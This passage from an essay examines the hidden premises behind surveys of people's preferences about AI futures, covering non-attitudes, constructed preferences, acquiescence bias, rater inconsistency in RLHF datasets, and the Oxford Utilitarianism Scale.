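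Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom made the same assumption in a 2012–2013 survey, reported in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025). They asked how likely it was that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 30 years of HLMI. The median answer was 90% in the AGI group, which they classed as theoretical, and 50% in the more technical TOP100 group. The two groups may have disagreed about how fast AI would improve after reaching human level, or they may have imagined different machines.

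### When it is reasonable to reject a stipulation

People have good reasons to distrust guarantees, so a respondent who rejects a stipulation isn't necessarily making a mistake. Ryazanov, Wang and colleagues point out in *Sensitivity to shifts in probability of harm and benefit in moral dilemmas* that psychologists and philosophers typically present the outcomes of dilemmas as certain, whereas real moral decisions almost always involve probabilities. Anyone who took promises of certain success at face value would be easy for salesmen and demagogues to exploit. Railton (2017) asks whether moral learning could account for puzzling patterns in people's intuitions about trolley problems. If it can, a reluctance to push someone off a bridge may draw on a lifetime's experience of what violence leads to, and an experimenter can't remove that influence by stipulating the outcome.

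People who accept a scenario may not give better answers than people who don't. *Deontology and Utilitarianism in Real Life*, which presents dilemmas based on historical events, reviews evidence that people are less willing to break moral rules when a dilemma's options and consequences are implausible. Since dilemmas have no correct answer, it is unclear whether plausible or implausible versions bias people more.

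A stipulation can also be so strange that it changes what a sensible person should want. One commenter defended people who say no to living forever by arguing that a world where something so contrary to their beliefs was true would have to be very weird, and they might not want to live in it. The argument applies equally to goods that appear by magic. It is less convincing for a civilization of 10 billion without overpopulation, which requires only a large enough planet or good enough technology.

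Reasonable doubt about the stipulation excuses the respondents, but it doesn't help an analyst who wants to know what people think of larger populations. If someone prefers 1 billion people because they reasonably expect 10 billion to be short of space, their answer doesn't show whether they think more happy people would make a future better. It also excuses only those who noticed the stipulation and had grounds to doubt it.

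An answer that includes the respondent's doubts is sometimes more useful than one that sets them aside. A government deciding whether to encourage larger families should care that people expect crowding, because they might be right. Over longer periods, people's reasons for their answers matter more. Suppose one person wants a small civilization only because large ones run out of room, while another wants one even if there is room for everyone. If an AI kept the population small for both of them and later found more room, keeping it small would then serve only the second person.

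## The premise that people already hold a preference to report

A respondent can accept a scenario as described and still have no opinion about it. Few people have wondered whether a civilization should stop after settling 1% of the stars it can reach, but many will pick an option if a researcher asks. An analyst who reports that option as what they want assumes that they wanted it before they read the question, or at least that they would have picked it however the researcher had asked.

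Two people might both say it would be bad if most minds were digital, meaning that they ran on computers instead of in brains. One has believed since childhood that only living things have souls. The other had never thought about digital minds before being asked, pictured a warehouse full of servers, and would have said "good" if an earlier question had mentioned a cure for dementia. A report that both oppose a digital future would describe only the first person fairly.

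### Four steps to an answer

*The psychology of survey response* (Tourangeau, Rips and Rasinski, 2000) proposes that answering a survey question has four components: comprehension, retrieval, judgment and response. Each includes smaller tasks. According to Effortmark's *Book review*, comprehension includes linking a question's key terms to concepts, and retrieval includes filling in details that memory lacks.

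Here is how the steps might go for the question "Would it be good or bad if most minds in the year 2500 were digital?"

| Step | What the respondent has to do | What might happen |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Work out what the question means | One person thinks of a copied human, another of a chatbot |
| Retrieval | Bring relevant beliefs and memories to mind | Films, news stories and earlier survey questions stand in for experience |
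| Judgment | Combine them into one view | Freedom from disease competes with the danger that someone pulls the plug |
| Response | Fit the view to one of the options | "It depends on who owns the computers" becomes "somewhat bad" |

The theory leaves open whether respondents already had a preference. Those with a settled view can retrieve it and skip most of the judging, while others have to form a judgment from whatever comes to mind.

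Some respondents skip retrieval and judgment and choose an answer that looks reasonable, or simply any answer. Krosnick and Presser (2009), in *Question and Questionnaire Design*, call this strong satisficing. Satisficing is more likely when a question is difficult, when respondents have little practice in thinking about the topic, and when they doubt that the survey will have useful consequences. A question about the year 2500 could easily meet all three conditions.

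There is little direct evidence that people go through the four steps in order, but the model is still useful for finding where an answer could go wrong. *The survey response process from a cognitive viewpoint* (Tourangeau, 2018) concludes that the model continues to generate good research, and that theories of satisficing and conversation supplement it.

### Stable attitudes, non-attitudes and constructed preferences

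*The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) opens with a joke about three baseball umpires, which Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler had used to compare views about values. The first umpire, who calls pitches as they look, represents the view that people read their values with some error, as they would their body temperature. The second, who calls pitches as they are, represents the view that people know their values as they know the multiplication table. The third, who insists that "they ain't nothing till I call them," represents the view that people often create a preference in the course of answering.

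Survey researchers have to add a less flattering possibility, which is that someone gives an answer without having a preference either before or after.

#### Stable attitudes

If people hold stable attitudes, a good question works like a thermometer. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, list four signs of such an attitude: it stays the same over time, survives a change to equivalent wording, fits the person's related attitudes, and predicts what the person does. (RLHF is a way of training AI on human judgments.)

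Some people surely have stable attitudes about AI futures. A committed utilitarian and a devout believer in souls could each answer the question about digital minds the same way tomorrow as today. The correlated answers in the Slate Star Codex survey suggest that at least some of the blog's readers had a settled view on creating new beings. But behavior is little help in identifying these attitudes, because almost nothing a person can do today would reveal a preference about the year 2500.

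#### Non-attitudes

The political scientist Philip Converse (1964) examined how the same Americans answered questions about the same political issues in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Many people switched sides between interviews. If they had been changing their minds, their answers should have differed more over four years than over two. On one issue, whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business, answers differed hardly any more over four years than over two.

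Converse explained this by dividing the public into two groups. One has a real opinion and keeps it, while the other in effect flips a coin every time. If a share s belongs to the first group, the probability that a randomly chosen person gives the same answer in any two interviews is

s + (1 − s)/2,

however much time passes between them. With s = 0.2, that is 60%, which looks like modest stability even though four out of five people have no opinion at all. Converse called their answers non-attitudes.

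People who do have opinions can produce the same pattern. In 1975 Christopher Achen, another political scientist, argued that much of the instability came from vague questions. Someone with a moderate view on housing may say "agree" one year and "disagree" the next because neither option fits, and this kind of error doesn't grow with time either. With AI futures, it is especially hard to tell whether unstable answers come from a lack of opinions or from vague questions, because the questions are both unfamiliar and vague.

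Questions about things that don't exist make a cleaner test. Around 1980, George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati asked people about an imaginary "Public Affairs Act", and about a third gave an opinion. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser got similar results with real but obscure laws on monetary control and agricultural trade. In *Opinions on Fictitious Issues*, Bishop, Tuchfarber and Oldendick (1986) later ran a split-ballot experiment on three invented issues, then repeated it. They concluded that people offer such opinions largely because they feel pressure to answer, which comes from how researchers present the question and how interviewers handle "don't know".

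These results don't mean that most survey answers are empty. Two-thirds of people declined to judge the imaginary act, even when they weren't explicitly invited to decline. But it is easy to admit that you haven't heard of a law. It may be harder to say "I don't know how I feel" in response to a question about digital minds, which is only about your feelings.

People's answers about a law they don't know are not always random. Someone who hears "monetary control" may guess, rightly or wrongly, that the law would fight inflation, and favor it because of a real attitude towards inflation. Similarly, a respondent who takes "digital mind" to mean a chatbot may be reporting a firm opinion of chatbots.

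#### Constructed preferences

The best evidence that people construct preferences comes from gambles. Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein ran one of their experiments on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, using pairs of bets and chips worth 25 cents each.

| Bet | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer | 11 in 12, to win 12 chips | 1 in 12, to lose 24 chips | +9 chips |
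| Riskier | 2 in 12, to win 79 chips | 10 in 12, to lose 5 chips | +9 chips |

Gamblers split about evenly when they chose between these two bets. But when they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, about 88% asked more for the riskier one. Even among those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% put a higher price on the riskier one. So which bet these people preferred depended on which of two apparently equivalent questions they answered.

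Slovic attributes much of this to a match between question and answer. A price is an amount of money, so setting one draws attention to the amount one could win. When researchers replaced cash prizes with things like restaurant dinners and movie passes, the share of reversals fell from 41% to 24%, as this explanation predicts, though many reversals remained unexplained.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding. They tried to rule out 13 possible flaws, including the chance that participants behaved oddly because the experimenters were psychologists, but the reversals persisted. Later experimenters eliminated them by using markets in which people traded repeatedly, saw the results and lost heavily when their choices were inconsistent. Questionnaire respondents can't practice choosing the long-term future in this way.

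Questions about AI futures might produce similar reversals. "How many people should there be?" draws attention to numbers by calling for one, whereas "Which world is better?" may make people think about what it would be like to live there. The answer format may also partly explain why people in the studies by Caviola and colleagues demanded a much larger happy majority when they answered with a number of people than with a percentage.

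In *Value Elicitation: Is There Anything in There?* (1991), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff contrasted the view that people have a ready value for almost anything a researcher might ask about with the view that they have only a few basic values and must work out what these imply for each new question. Ready answers are most likely when people are familiar with the topic, have experienced the consequences, have heard others discuss it, and have few considerations to combine. Choosing one of Tegmark's 12 civilizations meets almost none of these conditions, unlike choosing what to have for dinner.

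This suggests that each of the three accounts is partly right for AI futures. Most people probably have stable basic values, such as a horror of torture and a wish not to be ruled by machines, but construct their choice between detailed scenarios as they read. If they lose interest or find that no basic value applies, they may end up with a non-attitude.

People who construct their answers are also easy to influence. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (2019), in *Poorly Thought-Out Values*, argue that when people don't know what they want, subtle changes in how researchers pose an issue can markedly affect the preferences people express. *Measuring Labile Values* adds that whoever asks the questions can cause random errors, systematic errors or judgments that are too extreme. An analyst who finds strong feelings about digital minds therefore can't assume that respondents had them before the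 survey.

### Agreeing, and being allowed not to know

Some respondents tend to agree with whatever a survey puts in front of them. Krosnick and Presser pool several kinds of evidence for this agreement bias, or acquiescence:

- Across 10 studies, 52% of people agreed with a statement, but only 42% disagreed with its opposite.
- Across 7 studies, 22% agreed with both a statement and its reversal, while 10% disagreed with both.
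- Across 8 studies, on average 14% more people agreed with a statement than chose the same view when the question offered both sides.

Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content, has an estimated average effect of about 10%. That would be enough to turn a minority into a majority on a close question, but probably not enough to explain the strong agreement in the survey for MacAskill's book that people in the distant future matter as much as people today. Acquiescence is more common when questions are difficult and when respondents are tired or have less formal education, so the average may understate its effect on a long questionnaire about superintelligence.

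Agreeing with two seemingly opposite statements is a sign of acquiescence only if the statements contradict each other. Nobody can consistently believe both that individuals are mainly to blame for crime and that social conditions are. But someone can consistently agree with both "Advanced AI would make life better" and "Advanced AI would make life worse" if the first makes them think of medicine and the second of surveillance.

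The tendency to agree is also fairly stable. Its correlation over time is about 0.75 after one month, 0.67 after four months and 0.35 after four years. A consistent answer therefore may not reveal a genuine preference, since someone who agreed out of politeness one month may well do so again the next.

Krosnick and Presser recommend replacing all agree/disagree, true/false and yes/no questions with scales labelled with the quality being measured, such as from "extremely bad" to "extremely good". This should reduce acquiescence, but someone with no view of digital minds can still pick a point on a scale.

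Offering an explicit "no opinion" option reduces non-attitudes but does not eliminate them. In studies by Schuman and Presser and by Bishop, the share of people who gave an opinion on the obscure or imaginary laws fell from about a third to around one in ten when the researchers offered this option first. Bishop's act did not exist, so even the remaining tenth could not have held a view of it.

Making respondents choose a side can change the results considerably. In leogao's poll on space colonization, 37% were in favor and 16% were opposed. If everyone else had had to choose and had split evenly, the result would have been about 60% to 40%. A journalist could then have reported that most Americans want to colonize space, although nearly a quarter of the sample would have picked that answer at random.

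However, some people who say "don't know" do have something to report. Krosnick and Presser cite a national survey in which open questions measured political knowledge better when interviewers discouraged "don't know", perhaps because some people know an answer but aren't sure that they do. Similarly, a shy respondent who dislikes digital minds might say "don't know" because the subject sounds technical. Leaving out a neutral midpoint is also a problem, because people who would have chosen it tend to pick one of the neighboring points at random.

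### What unstable answers can still tell us

Even if individual answers wobble, the average may not. Write a person's rating as

r = a + b + e,

where a is the person's attitude, b is the effect of the wording and e is chance. If e typically moves a rating by 25 points on a 100-point scale, averaging over 1,000 people leaves a chance error of only 25/√1,000, or about 0.8 points. But if everyone reads the same wording, averaging over people does nothing about b. To reduce that, a researcher has to average over several wordings as well, and it works only if their effects point in different directions.

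Ghafouri and colleagues give a good example, although they use it to make a different point. They analyzed PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI were on a scale from 0 to 100. In three cases, the same people rated two wordings of what Ghafouri and colleagues considered the same request.

| Request | Mean, first wording | Mean, second wording | Raters whose two scores differed by more than 30 points |
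|---|---|---|---|
| Where Goldman Sachs executives studied | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5% |
| How to find security flaws in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22% |
| How to push a nuclear reactor past its safety limits | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24% |

Individual raters were about equally unstable on the last two requests. For the app, increases and decreases nearly canceled out, but for the reactor, the changes moved the average by 15 points. A fifth of the raters changed their scores drastically, which the averages alone would not have shown. Someone who looked only at individual raters might have dismissed the app ratings as noise.

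The three requests are in the same order in both wordings, so a rank order can hold even when the exact scores change. The order is less reliable for requests with similar scores. A story about children tormenting a stray cat had a mean harm rating of 68.2, which puts it below the reactor request in one wording and above it in the other.

The raters were inconsistent only if the two wordings mean the same thing. The first reactor request is for steps to increase reactivity while "ignoring alarms". The second is for a plan to "maximize reactor power output" by suppressing automatic shutdowns. A rater might reasonably have taken the first for sabotage and the second for an engineer's bad idea. Every test of this kind relies on its own hidden premise, that the difference in wording should not change a sensible person's answer.

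Non-attitudes can also distort an average. Let s be the share of respondents with a real view, p the share of those who say yes, and g the share of everyone else who says yes. The survey then finds

s · p + (1 − s) · g

in favor. With s = 0.3, p = 0.8 and g = 0.5, the result is 59%. The coin flippers have diluted a large majority, but it is still on the right side. Now let only 30% of people with a view say yes, while agreement bias leads 65% of the rest to do so. The result is 54.5% in favor, although people who have thought about it are against by more than two to one. A larger sample would only make the analyst more confident in the wrong conclusion.

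Rank orders can be unreliable too. The casino gamblers reversed their ranking of two bets. Krosnick and Presser report that if a list leaves out options that many people would have mentioned in an open question, the ranking of the remaining options can change. Adding an "other" option doesn't usually help, because people tend to stick to the options they see. If Tegmark had included a future in which nobody builds superintelligence and life otherwise goes on much as now, his 12 scenarios might have come out in a different order.

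Ghafouri and colleagues accept that variation can be informative when preferences are constructed. If a person chooses A over B in 75% of contexts, it is defensible to call this a weak preference for A. But someone has to decide which contexts count. For a question about soup, one could use the situations in which people buy soup. It is much less clear how many versions of the question about digital minds should mention dementia and how many should mention servers.

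### Training AI on answers that may not be preferences

The same premise matters for AI systems because developers train them on human judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate a model's replies. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict these judgments, and adjust the first model so its replies get high predicted scores.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that this relies on three assumptions: raters have preferences about the replies, the task captures these preferences, and combining many ratings recovers what matters when raters disagree. Researchers have mostly debated the third, asking, for example, whether a model should follow the majority or adapt to each group. Ghafouri and colleagues think the first two should be examined first, since there is no point in finding a fair way to combine preferences if some of the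 answers aren't preferences.

The logic is sound, but their evidence about how often this happens is weaker. One source is PRISM, a dataset in which people from many countries rated AI replies. Among 683 pairs of ratings in which the same person judged nearly identical exchanges, 136 differed by at least 15 points out of 100. In 44 of these, the message, reply and model were identical, and Ghafouri and colleagues sorted those 44 by hand.

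| Classification | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | One person rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | A reply that merely repeated the user's message got 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing with a political statement got 63 and 85 |

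All 44 cases were selected because they were inconsistent, so they can't show what share of ratings are non-attitudes. The classification also depended partly on whether the researchers could imagine anyone having a stable preference about the content. They couldn't for generic content such as greetings, so they classified all 18 of those cases as non-attitudes. But a rater might have had reasons the researchers didn't think of, such as comparing a greeting with better or worse ones from other models.

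More importantly for questions about AI futures, only 4 of the 44 cases involved ethical or political content. Three of these were constructed preferences, one was the unsettled preference in the table, and none was a non-attitude. This fits the idea that people usually have something to draw on when values are at stake, but four cases are too few to establish it.

In PluriHarms, the headline rate of inconsistency is 36%, but it includes pairs of requests that deserved different ratings. A stricter count, limited to large gaps between equivalent requests and clear reversals between unequal ones, gives 11.6%. Ghafouri and colleagues also tested the effect of wording on 15 new participants, who rated two pairs of reworded requests. The average rating shifted by 17.7 points, and the shift was statistically significant for one of the pairs. Yet only about 13%, or two people, changed any rating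 by 15 points or more. These figures are hard to reconcile. Given the reported spread, the larger shift must have been about 26 points, which would require that those two people changed their ratings by nearly the whole scale while everyone else moved by almost 15 points in the same direction. The survey adds very little to the evidence from the larger datasets.

Their most striking result concerns what happens if one removes the least consistent raters. The majority verdict on whether a request is harmful then changes for 18.6% of requests. The less consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings about 13 points lower than the other half, so the errors don't simply average out. (Removing that half would raise the overall mean by about half as much, if both halves rated equally many requests.)

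Filtering out inconsistent raters may not leave the most trustworthy ones. Someone who gives almost every request a harm score near 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the filter may favor people who rate nearly everything as harmful over people who make distinctions. Ghafouri and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether filtering or weighting raters by consistency leads to better reward models. They also acknowledge that many RLHF tasks, such as choosing between a clearly good reply and a clearly bad one, probably rest on stable preferences.

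#### Values that researchers measure without defining

Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, reviewed 94 papers to see how researchers who try to align AI with human values think about those values. They found that 79% of the papers neither defined nor described values, yet 90% treated them as measurable and 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them. Just over half treated values as static.

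The sample partly explains the emphasis on preferences. Smart and colleagues began with four influential papers, most of them about training on human feedback, and collected papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited them. Researchers who cite work on learning from preferences will tend to use preferences. The coding also involved judgment. Pairs of coders agreed 89% of the time on whether values were measurable, but only 75% of the time on whether the paper defined them.

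Different ways of asking for a preference often produce conflicting answers. This is worrying because, without an account of what a value is, it is hard to know which answer to believe. A researcher can sensibly measure something without fully defining it. People measured temperature long before they understood heat, but different thermometers agreed with each other.

#### "Political freedom" in Sri Lanka

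Muthugala, Supryadi and colleagues (2026) found such a conflict in *LKValues*. They were designing a survey in Sinhala, Tamil and English to identify the values of Sri Lankan society, which they would then use to train and test language models. When they asked directly how important "political freedom" was, many people chose "not very important" options, but people endorsed the idea more strongly when the question described a concrete situation. The researchers concluded that respondents were unfamiliar with the term and weren't rejecting the value, so they relied more on scenarios for abstract ideas.

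Their explanation is plausible. Satterfield (2001), in *In Search of Value Literacy*, argues that emotionally neutral, direct questions don't suit the way people think and speak about some ethical values. But Muthugala and colleagues describe the contrast as a pilot observation and give no percentages. Respondents may instead have sided with a sympathetic person in the scenario. Or they may have thought that people should be free to protest but that food and safety matter more, in which case both answers were accurate.

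Scenarios were also inconclusive in the full survey of 205 people. Political freedom got 43%, short of the majority that Muthugala and colleagues required for keeping a value. Peace got 32% and anti-corruption 8%. Some of the questions probably didn't capture the values the researchers had matched them with, since it is hard to believe that so few Sri Lankans care about peace or honest government. The researchers also caution against treating the percentages as a direct measure of social importance.

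"Rights for digital minds" could cause the same problem as "political freedom". Someone might call such rights unimportant, then read a story in which a company deletes a digital person who is begging to live, and object to the deletion. An analyst who treats the reaction to the story as the better measure assumes that the story revealed a value the respondent already had, but it may have created that value.

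#### Turning survey answers into training data

In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) built a training dataset from a values survey of more than 150,000 people in 92 countries. They sorted its 59 groups of questions into three kinds. *Prescriptive* questions are about how people ought to behave or what goals are worth pursuing, *descriptive* ones are about how the world is, and *primitive* ones are about basic convictions, such as belief in God, or personal practices. They kept only the 41 prescriptive groups, because the others don't specify what an AI should recommend.

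Two coders, working independently, agreed on whether a group was prescriptive in about 80% of cases. Agarwal and colleagues kept 35 groups that at least one coder had called prescriptive and added 6 more after a second look.

This selection makes an answer more likely to be about values, but it doesn't show that the respondent had a settled view. It can also remove the reasons behind an answer. Suppose a survey asks whether computers can feel and whether digital minds should have legal rights. Only the second question is prescriptive, so only its answers are kept. Two people might answer no to it, one because they are sure that computers feel nothing and the other because they fear that digital voters would outnumber humans. Good evidence of feelings in computers would give the first person a reason to reconsider, but an AI given only the two "no" answers couldn't infer that.

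However, the survey answers are not just noise, because they differ systematically by country. Agarwal and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict which of five countries a respondent came from. It was right 89% of the time using the original answers and 78% using the training data made from those answers, compared with 20% for random guessing. Some of its success might come from national habits of answering, such as a greater readiness to agree, but much of it likely reflects real differences in values.

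The process loses how strongly people felt. Agarwal and colleagues created the training data by having language models turn each person's answers into realistic requests for advice, each with one reply that the person would supposedly prefer and one that they would not. They instructed the models to "take sides", avoid sounding neutral and argue strongly for the selected answer, and to write five such examples for every group of questions. A respondent who ticked "agree" mainly to finish the survey could therefore be represented in the data by five examples expressing firm convictions.

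## What moral-psychology scales can separate

Researchers can infer little about a person's reasons from a single answer. Psychologists who study morality therefore tend to ask several related questions and combine the answers into a scale, which can sometimes distinguish between people who reach the same conclusion from different premises. Researchers could use such a scale alongside a question about AI futures, but how much they would learn depends on what the scale measures and how well.

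### How a scale differs from a single question

The statements in a scale are its items. Psychologists often model a person's answer x to one item as

x = ν + λη + e,

where η is the person's level of some trait, λ is how strongly the item responds to that trait, ν is how readily people agree with the item regardless of the trait, and e is everything else, such as an odd reading of one word. Averaging over several items reduces the influence of e, because someone who misreads one item needn't misread the next.

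Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that doesn't come from such errors. If each pair of items correlates at r, the usual estimate for a scale of k items is

α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

If items correlate at 0.3 on average, a single item has a reliability of 0.3, a five-item scale 0.68 and a nine-item scale 0.79. But a reliable scale can still measure the wrong thing. If some people agree with every statement, answers to the items will correlate whatever the items are about.

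To find out what a scale measures, researchers use factor analysis to identify groups of items whose answers rise and fall together. They also check whether scores correlate with what they should. Before comparing groups, such as speakers of two languages, they test whether the items work the same way in each group (measurement invariance).

| Level of invariance | What the groups share | What researchers can compare |
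|---|---|---|
| Configural | The same items belong to the same traits | Only the general structure |
| Metric | Also the same λ for each item | How the trait relates to other things |
| Scalar | Also the same ν for each item | Average scores |

If a translator uses a harsher word for "obliged", that item's ν falls, and speakers of that language will seem less generous than they are.

### The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale

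For years, psychologists measured utilitarian thinking with dilemmas like the footbridge case, where willingness to push a man to his death to save several others counted as a "utilitarian judgment". In *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2017) objected that this leaves out another part of utilitarianism, equal concern for everyone, even at great personal sacrifice. On the dilemmas, a psychopath with no qualms about killing looks strongly utilitarian, while a woman who has given a kidney to a stranger and most of her money to distant charities looks like the opposite if she recoils from pushing anyone.

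Evidence supported the objection. Several studies had linked willingness to sacrifice people in moral dilemmas with psychopathic traits, and others had found that people are more willing to sacrifice others when it benefits themselves or their own group.

Kahane and colleagues wrote 94 candidate items to cover both parts of the theory. After 11 philosophers reviewed the items, 960 people completed a revised set of 77 online. Factor analysis produced four groups of items. The researchers dropped the group about honesty and promises, partly because few people, whatever their moral views, think lying is always wrong. They also dropped the group about traditional morality, partly because plenty of non-utilitarians reject strict rules about sex and punishment. Respondents rate the nine remaining items from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

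| Subscale | Items, in brief |
|---|---|
| Impartial beneficence | You must give up a leg if nothing else will save someone's life in an emergency |
| | We should feel obliged to give a kidney to someone who needs one, since one is enough to stay healthy |
| | We should care equally about all human beings on the planet, without favoring those close to us |
| | Failing to help is just as wrong as actively harming |
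| | It is wrong to keep money you don't really need if it could do a lot of good elsewhere |
| Instrumental harm | It is right to harm an innocent person if that is a necessary means to helping several others |
| | A short period of political oppression is right if nothing else will secure people's overall happiness |
| | Torturing an innocent person is permissible if necessary to stop a bomb that would kill hundreds |
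| | Innocent people must sometimes die as collateral damage if this saves more people overall |

The correlation between the subscales was 0.04 among the 960 people and 0.14 in a second sample of 282. It was 0.75 among 81 academics and graduate students in moral philosophy, presumably because people who accept utilitarianism as a theory accept both parts. But Kahane and colleagues deliberately recruited philosophers from both utilitarian and anti-utilitarian circles, and having many people at the extremes of a sample raises the correlation.

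In the second sample, the subscales often pointed in different directions.

| Measure | Impartial beneficence | Instrumental harm | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money given to charity from an imaginary bonus | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.31 |
| Empathic concern | 0.33 | −0.16 | 0.14 |
| Psychopathic traits | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| Protecting the environment for future people | 0.14 | −0.21 | 0.03 |

Two of these published correlations seem to be missing a minus sign. The total is the average of the nine items, so the other figures imply a correlation of about −0.09 between impartial beneficence and psychopathic traits, and about −0.03 between the total and support for protecting the environment. With or without the minus signs, someone who looked only at the total would conclude that utilitarian leanings are unrelated to support for protecting the environment for future people, when one part of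 those leanings goes with more support and the other with less.

The subscales may be a little less separate than they look. While refining the scale, the researchers removed an item partly because it mixed harm with impartiality, and removing such items makes subscales look more independent. People who scored higher on impartial beneficence were also somewhat more willing to approve of sacrifices in dilemmas (a correlation of 0.21, against 0.32 for instrumental harm), and the difference between these correlations was not statistically significant.

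The items have hidden premises of their own. Someone who thinks torture never produces reliable information may reject the torture item for that reason, and the scale will count this as a moral objection to harm. Someone who doubts that one kidney is enough to stay healthy will score as less generous than they are.

### Two people with the same total

Ruth and Karl are invented respondents who both complete the scale.

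| | Ruth | Karl |
|---|---|---|
| Answer to each of the five impartial beneficence items | 6 | 2 |
| Answer to each of the four instrumental harm items | 1 | 6 |
| Sum of all nine answers | 34 | 34 |
| Total score (average answer) | 3.8 | 3.8 |

Ruth would give away a kidney but never torture anyone, while Karl would allow torture but keep his kidney. Each scores 3.8 overall, close to the public's average of about 3.5, so both look like ordinary people with lukewarm views. Someone whose views really are lukewarm, and who answers 4 seven times and 3 twice, gets the same score.

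Suppose Ruth and Karl both choose the Benevolent Dictator from Tegmark's 12 scenarios, Ruth because she imagines an AI that cares for everyone equally and Karl because he doesn't object to oppression that works. If the AI later locked up a few peaceful dissidents to make most people happier, Ruth would be horrified and Karl would not. Their subscale scores would have partly predicted this difference.

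Kahane and colleagues divided their second sample into high and low scorers on each subscale, and 114 of the 282 people had such a profile, high on one and low on the other. For this reason, they recommend giving priority to the subscale scores. Others are more willing to use total scores. *The German translation of the Oxford utilitarianism scale*, for example, treats an overall score as a measure of general agreement with utilitarianism.

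### How well the scale travels

*Structural Validity Evidence for the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale Across 15 Languages* (Oshiro, McAuliffe and colleagues, 2024) is the largest test of the scale and compared the English version with 14 translations. Six translations (French, Italian, Russian, Slovak, Spanish and Turkish) reached configural invariance, and none reached scalar invariance. Oshiro and colleagues advise against comparing scores on the other eight, which include Chinese and German, with scores on the English version.

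The English version had problems too. With 6,325 respondents, it missed one of the standards of statistical fit that Kahane and colleagues had set. Most reliability estimates across the languages were between 0.5 and 0.7, which is low but unsurprising for subscales of four or five items. But most differences in how items worked across languages were small or medium, and a small difference may not matter much in practice.

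Results within one language are more encouraging. Pascual-Soler, Berrios-Riquelme and colleagues (2025), in *Oxford Utilitarianism Scale*, gave a Spanish version of the scale to 3,427 people in Spain, Chile and Colombia and found the same two subscales and measurement invariance across the three countries.

The weak correlation between the subscales may not hold everywhere. *People Who Identify with All of Humanity* used a Chinese version and reported reliabilities of 0.79 for impartial beneficence, 0.86 for instrumental harm and 0.89 for all nine items together. Those figures imply that the subscales correlated at about 0.7, nearly as strongly as among the moral philosophers. Agreement bias is a simpler explanation than a sample made up entirely of committed utilitarians and their opponents, which seems unlikely. Agreeing is the utilitarian answer on all nine items, so anyone who tends to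 agree will score high on both subscales.

### What the nine items leave out

The scale wasn't designed for questions about AI futures, and people who disagree about the most important premises could answer all nine items alike.

| Premise | Two people who could give the same nine answers |
|---|---|
| Population size | A follower of the total view and a follower of the average view |
| Value of resources | Someone who thinks empty galaxies are wasted and a preservationist |
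| Nonhuman minds | Someone who thinks digital people matter as much as we do and someone who thinks computers feel nothing |
| Duties that don't depend on outcomes | A strict believer in duty and an egoist, who both disagree with everything |

The item about equal concern covers only human beings on this planet, so strictly speaking it excludes both colonists on Mars and digital minds. Disagreement with the items is even harder to interpret, because Kahane and colleagues did not intend the scale to distinguish between ways of rejecting utilitarianism.

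Other instruments fill some of these gaps. The *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* measures how much weight people give to care, fairness, loyalty to one's group, authority and purity. It could separate the believer in duty from the egoist. One item states that it can never be right to kill a human being, which a strict utilitarian has to reject. But a pacifist and someone who would kill only in self-defense answer it differently, even though both may believe in duties and care equally about suffering. Agreement with the item also doesn't show whether a respondent would count deleting a digital person as killing.

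Moral expansiveness measures deal with nonhumans more directly. Respondents rate how much moral concern they have for various beings and things, from relatives to animals and forests, and researchers could add digital minds to the list. The hidden premise would be that a high rating means respondents value the thing for its own sake, but someone may rate a coral reef highly because fishermen depend on it. A low rating for digital minds could mean respondents believe either that digital minds couldn't suffer or that their suffering wouldn't matter.

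Psychologists have developed the Longtermism Beliefs Scale to measure views about the distant future. *Intergenerational concern relates to constructive coping and emotional reactions to climate change* (Syropoulos, Law and colleagues, 2024) describes three principles behind longtermism: concern for future generations, acknowledging humanity's "vast potential" if the risk of extinction falls, and recognizing that people today can shape a positive future. Only the first is purely a matter of what someone cares about. A person may care deeply about people a million years from now and still think that nobody alive today can affect them. Someone who expects the future to contain much suffering may see vast potential as a threat.

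Researchers often use this scale to sort people into "longtermists", whose concern extends to both near and distant generations, and everyone else. According to Syropoulos and colleagues, longtermists also show more moral concern for animals, rainforests and coral reefs. An analyst therefore can't assume that longtermists want to fill the galaxy with homes, because some of them may be preservationists.

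Even simple concern for future generations is hard to measure. *Responsibility to future generations* covers older European surveys in which 25% to 79% of people expressed this concern. In one survey, interviewers noted whether people mentioned future generations unprompted, while in another, people chose from a list of reasons. The surveys also differed in other ways, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of the question format.

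Sometimes an experiment is more informative than a scale. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* asked people to judge human extinction and told some of them that humanity would otherwise have a future "better than today in every conceivable way". Comparing their answers with those of people who weren't told this shows whether the expected quality of the future affects their judgments, at least if they accept the stipulation.

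None of these instruments tests whether people add up welfare across populations of different sizes, or whether they think unused stars are wasted. The experiments by Caviola and colleagues remain the best source on population size. Researchers would have to write and test new items about the value of resources.

### Giving the scales to language models

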